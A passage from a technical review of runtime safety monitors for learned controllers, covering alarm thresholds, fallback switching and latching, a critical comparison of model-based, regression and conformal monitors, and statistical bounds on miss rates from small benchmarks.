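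The part of the curve that matters depends on how common hazards are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of approaches are hazardous and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, B is better. At its best setting, its expected loss is equivalent to 0.25 false alarms per approach, compared with 0.32 for A. If only 0.1% are hazardous, A is better, with an expected loss of 0.05. B's lowest expected loss is then 0.10, which it reaches when switched off.

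Experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show that monitors can do well on such scores without being clearly useful in practice. They applied five measures of detection and timing, including three versions of the area under the curve, to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitor was clearly better than the reference value in 61 of the 75 comparisons. But when they calculated the cost of stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run at step 168 cost less than the monitor that tracked the arm's movement.

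Evaluators also need to match the error rates that occur on new data, because the intended rates can be far off. One monitor in the same study ranked failures well, but a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on validation runs gave 26.5% on test runs.

### Adapting the threshold to the severity of violations

Adaptive conformal prediction reacts equally to every error, whether or not any harm follows. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the reaction depend on severity. Their method adjusts a safety margin inside the controller, but an alarm threshold could follow the same update:

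$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - L_t), \qquad L_t = e_t\,(1 + \beta c_t).$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ is the target, $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $e_t$ is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The new term $c_t$ is the severity of the violation, between 0 and 1, and is 0 if there was none. The designer chooses $\beta$, and $\beta = 0$ gives the standard method.

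The long-run average of $L_t$ equals $\varepsilon$. If the controller can always find a command that respects the margin, a violation can occur only when the prediction error exceeds the margin. In the long run, violations therefore occur in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, and their average severity per step is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$.

For example, a designer who wants violations in at most 10% of steps and an average severity of at most 0.01 would choose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a harmless prediction error lowers $\varepsilon_t$ by 0.009, while a violation of severity 0.5 lowers it by 0.059. Each correct step raises it by only 0.001, so the system stays conservative for much longer after a severe violation than after a harmless error.

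Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of 10,000 steps, with tasks that rewarded the system for leaving the permitted region. These are some of the results for a car on a hill:

| Method | Target | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task cost (scaled, lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
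| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.0001 | −1.88 |

With the same 10% target, the cost-aware method had about a quarter as many violations as the standard method. The paper concludes from such comparisons that the cost-aware method provides better safety for a modest loss of performance. But the standard method with a 1% target beat the cost-aware method with a 10% target on all three measures. Much of the cost-aware method's apparent advantage may therefore come from being stricter at the same nominal target. Comparing the methods at matched violation rates would show how much the severity term contributes.

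The method also learns about severity only from violations that have happened. This is acceptable when the violation is a vehicle drifting slightly out of its lane, but not when it is a collision on the runway.

### How long an alarm can wait

The threshold rule treats an alarm as a single decision, but a monitor decides again after every reading. Suppose there is a 5% risk that the vehicle is crossing, the next report will show for certain whether it is, and a miss is again 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Measured in unnecessary go-arounds, an immediate alarm has an expected loss of 0.95. Waiting has no expected loss if a go-around will still work after the next report. If the delay would make a needed go-around fail with probability $q$, waiting has an expected loss of $0.05 \times 99q = 4.95q$, which is lower than 0.95 as long as $q$ is below 19%. In that case the monitor should wait,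 even though the risk is five times the 1% threshold. The threshold rule applies at the last moment when the fallback still works.

With a good model, engineers can calculate the latest safe moment to raise the alarm. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 50 metres from a wall and needs 25 metres to stop, so it has to brake within 1.25 seconds. If the monitor takes a reading every half second, the time left at the first three readings is 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25 seconds. The monitor has to raise the alarm at the third reading because the fourth would come too late.

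*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) uses the same rule, under which the monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the certificate's remaining time is no longer than one sampling interval. Engineers must prove in advance that the fallback can handle every state in which this switch could occur. The rule also assumes that switching is instantaneous. If the car's brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, the monitor would have to switch once 0.8 seconds remained, which in the example means one reading earlier. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automate proofs that the monitor samples often enough and that the system returns to a lower risk within a set time.

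An earlier switch is sometimes better than the latest possible one. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses the switching time by weighing how recoverable the system would be, how much the recovery would improve on continuing, and how abrupt the handover would be. It excludes any time after the run has lost its certificate, even if the run would later return to the certified region.

A fallback plan must also be ready when the alarm comes. The design in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) computes a sequence of fallback commands in advance, so an alarm only has to start it. The sequence brings the system into a recovery region within a fixed number of steps, as long as disturbances and perception errors stay within assumed limits.

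Some monitors delay the alarm to filter out brief sensor errors. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, describe a monitor for an aircraft that taxies along the centre line of a runway, steered by a neural network that interprets camera images. The architecture is inspired by ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall back to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 metres sideways in that time.

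If 1% of readings were wrong independently of one another, requiring three hazard readings in a row before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to one in a million. But errors from dirt on a camera lens persist, so waiting for three readings would do little to filter them out and would still delay correct alarms.

He and colleagues also simulated runs from different starting positions to see how far the aircraft strays from the centre line in normal operation. It stayed within 30 feet in almost no runs and within 40 feet in about half. An alarm at 40 feet would therefore interrupt about half of these normal runs. Engineers would have to improve the controller or restrict the starting positions before they could use such a tight limit.

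### Returning control after an alarm

How much a false alarm disrupts operation also depends on how long the fallback keeps control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched monitors, which return control as soon as the alarm condition ends, from latched ones, which wait until a separate release condition is met.

An unlatched monitor can switch rapidly between the learned controller and the fallback. If the threshold is 1% and the risk estimate alternates between 0.9% and 1.1%, the monitor switches at every reading. Starting the fallback at 1% and releasing it only below 0.2% would prevent this but make each interruption longer.

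A false alarm does more harm with a permanent latch, which leaves the fallback in control after an alarm. Suppose a delivery robot has one false alarm per 100 hours of operation. If the fallback takes over for one minute each time, the learned controller loses about 0.02% of its operating time. With a permanent latch, the robot loses its learned controller for good after 100 hours on average. A latch can also interrupt a controller that was about to recover by itself. This happened with the weakened robot controller, for which scripted recovery did worse than continuing.

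Returning control to the main controller has its own risk if that controller really is faulty. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) normally has the backup controller bring the system back to a safe region and then stay in charge permanently. The paper also considers reactivating the main controller, which may propose unsafe commands again. The monitor can still block these commands because it checks every state they could lead to. A statistical monitor offers less protection. If it has a 5% chance of missing each hazard, independently of the others, and the faulty controller causes ten hazards, the chance of missing at least one is about 40%.

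Milder responses make false alarms less disruptive but may prevent fewer hazards. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced stop-and-reset with a scripted recovery, the penalty for acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. In Wang, Wei and colleagues' household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider its action reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) describes the same conflict for autopilots, whose recovery controllers are safe but likely to disrupt the mission.

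If a person has to act on the alarm, the threshold also affects how often they respond. Feldman and colleagues note that test pilots need clear criteria that warn them before a violation occurs. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of hazards but raises so many false alarms that the pilot responds to only 60% of its alarms. The pilot then fails to act on $1 - 0.95 \times 0.6 = 43\%$ of hazards. With a higher threshold, the monitor might miss 15% of hazards but the pilot might respond to 95% of its alarms, and would then fail to act on only 19% of hazards. These response rates are invented, and designers would have to measure the real ones with the monitor's intended users.

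## Comparing the designs on the same system

Researchers have tested most monitors on systems of their own choosing, so readers cannot rank the designs by their published error rates. Skurka and colleagues ran a model-based, a regression and a conformal monitor on the same simulated tasks and plotted each one's error rates beside those of the ideal monitor. Their own interval HMM came closest to the ideal, but they gave it information that the regression monitor apparently lacked, so the result does not depend on the designs alone.

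### The tasks, the monitors and the data

The three tasks are the aircraft landing, the evasion task with two robots that may collide, and the board game Snakes and Ladders, where the "violation" is reaching the last square. The game was mainly a sanity check.

| Task | States | Possible transitions | Readings per trace | Horizon (steps) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Board game | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
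| Evasion, smaller | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Evasion, larger | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Landing | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |

All tasks except the smaller evasion task also have a coarse version, which hides some of the system's variables from the learner. (No method learned a reasonable monitor for two larger landing models.)

The regression monitor uses the SGD regressor from the machine-learning library scikit-learn to fit a linear function of its inputs in many small steps. The conformal monitor comes from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*.

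Skurka and colleagues sampled the simulator until the interval HMM's risk intervals were narrow enough. They then trained the other two monitors once, on the largest number of samples this process had used. For the landing task, the learning curves extend to roughly 1.6 million simulated states, equivalent to 40,000 complete runs of 40 steps. They repeated every method ten times and tested the resulting monitors on 500 traces.

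### Error rates over all thresholds

The main plots show the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for every alarm threshold from 0 to 1. The area under each curve is the average rate over all thresholds. This is a different measure from the area under a curve of detections against false alarms. Each cell below gives the average miss rate, then the average false-alarm rate:

| Monitor | Landing | Coarse landing | Coarse board game |
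|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 72.5% / 16.4% | 71.3% / 16.7% | 68.9% / 4.3% |
| Interval HMM | 71.3% / 17.4% | 67.5% / 19.7% | 67.1% / 5.3% |
| Regression | 74.8% / 16.5% | 75.4% / 17.2% | 86.6% / 6.3% |
| Conformal | 38.3% / 50.3% | 31.7% / 59.1% | 50.6% / 49.3% |

Skurka and colleagues report that the interval HMM had a lower miss rate than the ideal monitor at every threshold on every task except the coarse board game. On that task, its miss rate was higher at some thresholds but slightly lower on average.

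The averages also show how high the monitors' estimates were. If a monitor reports a risk of $M$ for a hazardous trace, it misses the hazard at every threshold from $M$ to 1, which is a share $1-M$ of the range. For a safe trace, it raises a false alarm at every threshold below $M$. Averaging over the traces gives

$$\text{average miss rate} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{hazardous}], \qquad \text{average false-alarm rate} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{safe}].$$

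On the landing task, the ideal monitor estimated an average risk of 27.5% for hazardous traces and 16.4% for safe ones. These averages are close because the readings contain only limited information about which approaches will end in a collision. With an alarm threshold of 50%, even the ideal monitor must miss at least 45% of hazards, because an average of 27.5% means that at most 55% of the estimates for hazardous traces can be above 50%.

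The interval HMM's estimates were about one percentage point higher than the ideal ones in both groups, which is the slight overestimate a cautious monitor should have.

Caution raised the false-alarm rate by a different proportion on each task. On the smaller evasion task, the interval HMM's average rate was 21.4%, about 1.3 times the ideal monitor's 17.0%. On the coarse version of the larger task, it was 12.2%, about 1.5 times the ideal monitor's 8.0%.

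On the landing task, the regression monitor's averages were also close to the ideal ones. Skurka and colleagues object mainly to the shape of its curves, which were too smooth on every task. An ideal monitor's curves can have steps, because many traces may share the same risk. In the earlier table of 1,000 approaches, the ideal monitor's miss rate jumps to 6% at a threshold of 0.01, to 40% at 0.2 and to 100% at 0.7. A regressor that spreads its estimates between these values turns the steps into a slope. Its miss rate may then be wrong at the threshold an operator uses, even if it is right on average.

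Averaging over thresholds can hide such errors. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1%, but all thresholds below 2% together contribute only 2% of the average.

### The labels behind the rates

Skurka and colleagues do not define which test traces count as hazardous. The labels are probably the outcomes of the simulated runs, because the ideal monitor makes errors, and it would make none if a trace counted as hazardous whenever its true risk was above the alarm threshold.

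The landing figures fit this reading. With outcome labels, the ideal monitor's average estimate over all traces equals the base rate $b$, so

$$0.275\,b + 0.164\,(1-b) = b,$$

which gives a base rate of about 18%. A regressor trained on outcomes should have nearly the same average, and the regression monitor's is also 18%.

The conformal monitor's average estimate, calculated the same way, is 52%, almost three times the base rate. This explains why, averaged over thresholds on the landing task, it missed about half as many hazards as the ideal monitor and raised three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues conclude that the model-free monitors lack accuracy and compromise safety. The averages support the accuracy claim for the conformal monitor, but they support the safety claim only for regression.

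### Training and response times

For the larger evasion task, with a loose stopping rule for refinement, Skurka and colleagues give these approximate times:

| Monitor | Training | One risk estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval HMM, with refinement | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Interval HMM, without refinement | 220 s | 20 ms |
| Plain HMM | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal (on a graphics processor) | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

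The interval HMM can produce 50 estimates a second, which would be enough for a monitor that receives a few position reports per second. Regression is more than 6,000 times faster and could run on much weaker hardware. It also trained in less than a tenth of the time the refined interval HMM needed, so the researchers could have tried a more flexible regressor without exceeding that HMM's training time. The conformal monitor's training time is not directly comparable, because only the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

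### What the model-based learner knew in advance

Skurka and colleagues gave the model-based learner the state variables and the possible transitions, which greatly narrows the problem. The landing task's 1,170 states form about 1.37 million ordered pairs, of which only 5,557 (0.4%) are possible transitions.

Its training runs also recorded the true states. A run of 40 states gives the model 39 transitions to count, but it gives a regressor that learns from outcomes only one label. This is a strength of the model-based design, but it depends on a simulator or instruments that reveal the true state.

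The tasks also suited an HMM because each task is an HMM, so a model with the right states can represent it exactly. An HMM may not represent a real runway exactly.

The plain HMM had the same states as the interval HMM, which helps separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the intervals. On the smaller evasion task, the plain HMM's average miss rate was 76.1% and its average false-alarm rate was 17.1%, almost identical to the ideal monitor's 76.1% and 17.0%. The interval HMM had a lower average miss rate, 70.6%, but a higher average false-alarm rate, 21.4%. Much of the model-based monitors' accuracy therefore probably comes from knowledge of the states and possible transitions, which the regression monitor apparently lacked.

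### Weaknesses of the regression baseline

The regression monitor's errors are more likely due to its inputs and linear form than to too little data. If its budget on the landing task was equivalent to 40,000 runs, about 7,000 of them ended in a violation, which is plenty for a linear model with a moderate number of inputs.

Skurka and colleagues name the regression routine but don't give its input features or settings. The features matter a great deal for a linear model. An HMM monitor outputs $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s)$, which is linear in the belief $b$, so a linear regressor could reproduce the ideal monitor exactly if it took that monitor's belief as input. It generally cannot do so from the raw readings, as in the earlier two-report example.

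A simplified board game shows how a linear fit can go wrong. The player's square is the only input, all 100 squares are equally common, and the game ends within the horizon if and only if the player is on one of squares 91 to 100. The best linear fit gives a risk of 0.313 on square 90, 0.319 on square 91 and only 0.367 on square 100. A monitor that uses this fit misses every "hazard" at a threshold of 0.5 but makes no errors at a threshold of 0.315.

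Comparing monitors at equal thresholds therefore penalises a regressor for badly scaled estimates even if it ranks the cases perfectly. This may partly explain the regressor's poor result on the coarse board game, where it missed 86.6% of hazards on average, though the real game's random dice rolls and hidden variables probably contributed too. Plotting misses against false alarms would show how much of the gap between monitors remains when each has a suitable threshold.

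### Weaknesses of the conformal baseline

Skurka and colleagues say the conformal monitor is inaccurate because it was designed for deterministic dynamics. The landing task is random, but that alone does not explain the size of the error.

A network trained on contradictory outcomes can still learn how often each occurs, and its average estimate should then be close to the base rate. An average estimate of 52% when the base rate is 18% suggests a calibration problem. Training data with too many hazards would have this effect, but the paper does not examine the cause.

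On the landing task, recalibration might have helped a lot. The conformal monitor's average estimate was 11 percentage points higher for hazardous traces than for safe ones, the same difference as the ideal monitor's. This does not prove that the two rank traces equally well, because a monitor can widen the difference by pushing its estimates towards 0 and 1. On the coarse board game, the conformal monitor hardly distinguished the two groups, with averages of 49.4% and 49.3%, so recalibration would probably not have been enough.

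The experiment also provides little evidence about conformal calibration itself, because sweeping the alarm threshold from 0 to 1 tests only the neural network's risk estimates. The results include neither label coverage nor a limit on misses.

A more suitable baseline was available, since the 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues also covers random dynamics.

### Evidence from the coarse versions

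The coarse versions reduce the model-based learner's advantage. On the landing task with all variables, the interval HMM's average miss rate was 1.2 percentage points below the ideal monitor's, and its false-alarm rate was 1.0 point above. On the coarse version, these differences grew to 3.8 and 3.0 points. The monitor became more cautious, but it was still much closer to the ideal than the conformal monitor was, and it missed fewer hazards than regression. This is some evidence that the design tolerates an incomplete list of variables.

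The evidence is limited because the learner kept the remaining state variables and knew which transitions between them were possible. The coarse landing model also used a looser stopping rule, with an average risk-interval width of 0.01 instead of 0.001, so some of the extra caution may come from less training. Hiding variables from the HMM also does not improve the regression features or adapt the conformal monitor to random dynamics.

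### A flight-test monitor that kept its limit on misses

Feldman and colleagues compared versions of one conformal monitor, changing only part of it each time. Their simulator draws the aircraft's unknown parameters at random before each flight, and the flight is then deterministic. The pilot applies full rudder in one direction for a second, then in the other for a second.

The monitor works in four steps:

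1. It takes the last three readings. Each contains six quantities, including the roll rate, the yaw rate and the lateral acceleration, so there are 18 numbers in total.
2. A linear model, fitted to safe flights, predicts the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead, which is the lead time that an alert needs.
3. The monitor gives this prediction the same kind of nearest-neighbour score as in the earlier drone experiments, so a low score means danger.
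4. The monitor raises an alert if the score is at or below a conformal threshold, which comes from 50 unsafe flights.

With 50 examples and a 5% target for missed hazards, the monitor has about a 2/51 (3.9%) chance of missing a new unsafe flight.

The researchers tested the monitor and four alternatives with ten training sets and 500 test flights. They counted a false alarm whenever an alert occurred during a safe flight.

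| Version | Input to the score | Score | False alarms compared with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Predicted quantities | Distance to examples | – |
| No prediction | Last three readings | Distance to examples | More |
| Compressed readings | 18 numbers reduced to 6 | Distance to examples | More |
| Current acceleration | Latest reading | Closeness to the known limit of 0.5 g | More |
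| Predicted acceleration | Predicted quantities | Closeness to the known limit | Fewer |

The full method's miss rate stayed below the target at every level the researchers tried. The version that used predicted acceleration slightly exceeded its target, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to averaging over few training sets. This is plausible because, with a 10% target and 50 unsafe examples, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration sets. The average over ten independent sets still has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

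Because every version aimed for the same miss rate, the researchers could compare false alarms directly. The two versions that use acceleration differ only in the prediction step, so their results show that predicting 0.25 seconds ahead helped. Compressing the readings with principal component analysis did not replace prediction, because that method preserves the variation in past readings whether or not it is relevant to what happens next.

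Knowing the safety limit also reduced false alarms. The full proposed method had to infer from examples which predicted states were dangerous. The best baseline, which outperformed it, used the same prediction but measured directly how close the acceleration would come to the limit.

Feldman and colleagues point out that such a custom score is often unavailable. Checking a safety requirement may take a structural analysis that is too slow to run in flight, or an expert's judgement after the flight. Learning from labelled examples is most useful in those cases. Engineers who already have a limit they can compute during operation should at least test a score based on it.

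The study shows that conformal calibration can keep misses within a set limit with only 50 hazardous examples, so the poor result of the conformal baseline in the comparison by Skurka and colleagues is weak evidence against conformal calibration in general. However, the study covers one manoeuvre on a linear aircraft model and does not compare a conformal monitor with an HMM. Its calibration and test flights also come from the same random process, so exchangeability holds by design.

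### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would give all the designs the same information, for example by running every method twice, once with the true states recorded in the training data and once with observations only. With recorded states, a neural network could learn to reconstruct the state before it predicts the risk. Without them, engineers could train the HMM with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates transition probabilities from observations alone. Skurka and colleagues avoid methods based on this algorithm because those methods are highly sensitive to their starting assumptions. This sensitivity would be a drawback of the model-based design when the states can't be recorded, and the present comparison leaves it out.

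Equal amounts of data may not be equally useful. The interval HMM could direct the simulator to states where its risk estimates were uncertain. Starting runs from these states changes the proportion of hazards in the data, so a regressor trained on the same runs without correction would learn the wrong base rate. Researchers could weight the runs to restore the original frequencies, or give all methods ordinary runs and report the benefit of targeted sampling separately. They should also measure data in simulated steps rather than runs, because a run that starts halfway through an approach is shorter than a complete one.

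The baselines need as much tuning as the proposed method. For regression, this means trying different input features and at least one flexible model that reads the whole trace, such as a recurrent neural network. The evaluators should choose among these models on separate validation runs, for example by Brier score. The conformal baseline should handle random dynamics, and its calibration cases should match the error rate that the evaluators want to limit.

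Evaluators should also compare false alarms at several matched miss rates, especially the low ones that matter for collisions. Because the true risk is known in these benchmarks, evaluators can also measure the error in each monitor's risk estimates without choosing a threshold. Skurka and colleagues report an average error of 0.012 with refinement and 0.014 without for the interval HMM on the landing task. Measuring this error for the regression and conformal monitors before and after recalibration would show how much of it comes from poor scaling.

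Pairs of monitors that differ in only one respect would show where an advantage comes from:

| Pair to compare | Effect that the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Interval HMM and plain HMM, trained on the same targeted runs | Intervals |
| Plain HMM trained with recorded states and trained on observations only | Recorded states |
| Plain HMM and recurrent network, both trained on observations only | Type of model |
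| The same risk score with a conformal threshold and with a threshold tuned on validation runs | Conformal calibration |

Skurka and colleagues have published an artifact for their experiments, so other researchers may be able to add several of these comparisons without building new tasks.

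## How benchmark size limits the conclusion

The interval HMM came closest to the ideal monitor on tasks with 101 to 2,161 states, but it may fail on larger models. The number of hazardous cases in the test also limits the conclusion, because a test with only ten hazards would measure the miss rate poorly even on a model with a million states.

### Larger models and less thorough training

Skurka and colleagues stopped refining the interval HMM once the average width of its risk intervals fell below a limit. They chose this limit according to the size of the benchmark:

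| Task | States | Steps per training run | Stopping limits tried | Test traces | Reasonable monitor learned |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| Board game | 101 | 20 | 0.001, 0.01 | 500 | Yes |
| Evasion, smaller | 1,001 | 30 | 0.01, 0.1 | 500 | Yes |
| Landing A, smaller | 1,170 | 40 | 0.001, 0.01 | 500 | Yes |
| Evasion, larger | 2,161 | 32 | 0.01, 0.1 | 500 | Yes |
| Landing A, larger | 10,760 | 160 | 0.01, 0.1 | 200 | No |
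| Landing B | 21,520 | 160 | – | – | No (timed out after 12 hours) |

Landing B has a more extensive model of sensor noise. Its coarse version did finish, but no method learned a reasonable monitor for it. As on the smaller tasks, refinement brought the interval HMM closer to the ideal monitor on the two large models that ran, and the interval HMM erred on the safe side where the plain HMM did not. But every monitor was so far from the ideal one that the researchers drew no strong conclusions.

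They suspect that the stopping limits were too loose and that violations were much rarer in these models. The two causes may be linked, because the limit is an absolute width. On the smaller landing task, a width of 0.01 is small compared with the average risk of about 18%. If the average risk were 0.5%, a risk interval from 0 to 10% would still meet a limit of 0.1, and the monitor would report 20 times the true risk. This would also explain why the same limits were adequate for the evasion tasks.

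The stopping limit also determined how much data the other methods received, because Skurka and colleagues trained them on the largest number of samples that refinement had used. With the starting values of Suilen and colleagues, narrowing the interval of one transition to 0.01 takes about 990 visits to its starting state, and narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 9,990. A looser limit on a larger model therefore gives every method less training data per state, including methods that do not use intervals.

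A regression monitor learns from outcomes, so the same number of runs is even less useful to it when violations are rarer. At a base rate of 18%, about 7,000 of 40,000 runs end in a violation, compared with 200 at 0.5%.

The failures on the largest models are therefore weak evidence about how any of the designs scales. As the number of states increased, runs also became longer and violations rarer, and the training did not keep pace. Junges and colleagues had already found that the number of states is a poor predictor of how long monitoring takes. A better test of scaling would increase the number of states while keeping the run length and the base rate of violations constant, and would give every method a fixed amount of data per state, for example 100 and then 1,000 visits.

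### What a test without misses proves

If 2% of traces are hazardous, a test of 500 traces contains about ten hazards. A monitor that catches all ten has an observed miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate may be much higher.

If the true miss rate is $m$ and the hazards are independent, the monitor catches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

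$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this gives 26%. A monitor that misses a quarter of all hazards would still catch all 10 hazards in the test about one time in 18.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of hazards that a monitor must catch without a miss to show that its miss rate is below $m$. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use this formula for software that estimates the age of shop customers, where a miss means that a minor passes as an adult. With confidence $c$,

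$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-m)}.$$

If a monitor misses no hazards in a benchmark, the benchmark needs 59 hazards to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. It needs 299 to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 1,500 for 0.2%. Only hazardous traces count, so if 2% of traces are hazardous, getting 299 hazards takes about 15,000 traces on average. A fixed set of 15,000 traces would contain fewer than 299 hazards about half the time. Evaluators can avoid this by simulating until they have 299 hazards.

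If the monitor misses $k$ of the $n$ hazards, the exact upper bound is the $m$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} m^i (1-m)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

| Hazards in the test | Bound with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

If a monitor misses one hazard, showing that its miss rate is below 1% takes 473 hazards, instead of the 299 needed with no misses. These bounds are one-sided. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* uses two-sided bounds, which also give a lower limit and split the 5% chance of error between the two ends. With no misses in ten hazards, the two-sided upper limit is 31%.

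The usual shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails when there are no misses, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews earlier warnings about this and the advice to use exact binomial intervals or the "rule of three", which approximates the upper bound after zero events as $3/n$. The rule gives 30% for ten hazards and 1% for 299.

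On the smaller landing task, a base rate of 18% means about 90 hazards in 500 traces. This is enough to distinguish monitors whose miss rates are far apart, but even a monitor that caught all 90 could have a true miss rate of up to 3.3%. On the largest models, a base rate of 2% means about four hazards in 200 traces, and a monitor that caught all four could still have a miss rate of up to 53%. For one comparison on the coarse version of landing B, memory limits reduced the test to 100 traces. At the same base rate, these would contain about two hazards, and a monitor that caught both could still have a miss rate of up to 78%.

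False alarms are much easier to measure than missed hazards because safe cases are plentiful. A monitor with no false alarms in 490 safe traces has a false-alarm rate below 0.6% at 95% confidence. The same test may still provide almost no information about how often the monitor misses hazards.

### Choosing the threshold or the monitor after the test

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold after the test, at the least strict value that catches every hazardous case. They warn that this can make a system look more reliable than it would with a threshold chosen in advance. The observed miss rate is zero by construction, so it isn't evidence that the monitor is good. The upper bound still holds for a new, independent case, because placing the threshold at the lowest of $n$ hazard scores gives the same formula as conformal calibration. But a poor monitor will raise more false alarms at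 this threshold than a good one.

A single unusual case can also determine such a threshold. In a simulated example, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues drew separate samples of 600 and 1,500 minors. The smaller sample happened to contain one minor with an unusually high age estimate, which led to a stricter threshold. With that threshold, the software would have asked 29% of adults for identification, compared with 23% under the threshold from the larger sample.

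The bound fails if evaluators test many monitors and report only the best. A monitor with a true miss rate of 26% has a 5% chance of catching all ten hazards in a test. If 20 such monitors erred independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one caught all ten. Evaluators should therefore use one set of hazards to choose the monitor and another to measure its miss rate.

### Hazards that resemble each other

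The formulas assume that the test hazards are drawn independently from the hazards that will occur in operation. Suppose that 299 test hazards come from 30 basic scenarios, with about ten nearly identical copies of each. If the monitor always gives the same result on every copy of a scenario, the test contains only 30 independent hazards, and catching all of them shows only that the miss rate is below 9.5%, not below 1%. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that count failures without considering whether the test scenarios are similar or redundant.

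A large number of hazards can also mislead if they are all of one kind. In the simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, all 262 failures ended at the same time limit, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly, even on tasks excluded from training.

### Paired tests for two monitors

Evaluators who compare two monitors should run both on the same traces, so that both face the same mix of easy and hard hazards. McNemar's test then uses only the hazards on which the monitors disagree. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this test over a comparison of two separate proportions.

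Let $b$ be the number of hazards that only monitor A misses and $c$ the number that only monitor B misses. If the monitors have equal miss rates, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

$$p = \min\left\{1,\ 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i} \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right\}.$$

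Suppose A misses five of ten hazards and B misses only one, which A also misses. Then $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, so $p = 2/16 = 0.125$. Although A missed five times as many hazards, the difference could easily be due to chance. To reach $p < 0.05$, the monitors must disagree on at least six hazards, and the same monitor must miss all of them. With ten hazards, the test can therefore only detect differences in miss rate of at least 60 percentage points.

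*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses a less strict variant, the mid-p test, because the exact test has little power in small samples. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Five disagreements, all in one direction, are then enough for significance at the 5% level, with $p = 0.031$ instead of 0.063, but the test no longer guarantees a false-positive rate below 5%.

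The result of a paired test depends on how many hazards both monitors miss, as well as on their miss rates. Suppose monitor A misses 20 of 100 hazards and monitor B misses 10. If A also misses all 10 that B misses, the monitors disagree on 10 hazards, all missed by A, and $p = 0.002$. If they never miss the same hazard, they disagree on 30, of which A misses 20 and B misses 10, and $p = 0.10$. Publishing each monitor's verdict on every trace would let readers run this test.

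A non-significant result is not evidence that two monitors are equally good. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a worked example in which McNemar's test had only about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference between two classifiers on 500 test items, and nearly an 80% chance on 2,000. When evaluators compare miss rates, the test items are hazards, so if 2% of traces contain a hazard, a test with 2,000 hazards requires about 100,000 traces.

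Benchmark size limited what Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) could conclude in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, where a robot policy succeeded in 97.2% of 500 simulated episodes. They estimate that a paired comparison on 500 episodes could detect only differences of at least 2.6 percentage points. The policy failed in only 2.8% of episodes, so an improvement would have had to prevent almost every failure to be detectable.

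### Why repeated training runs do not replace hazards

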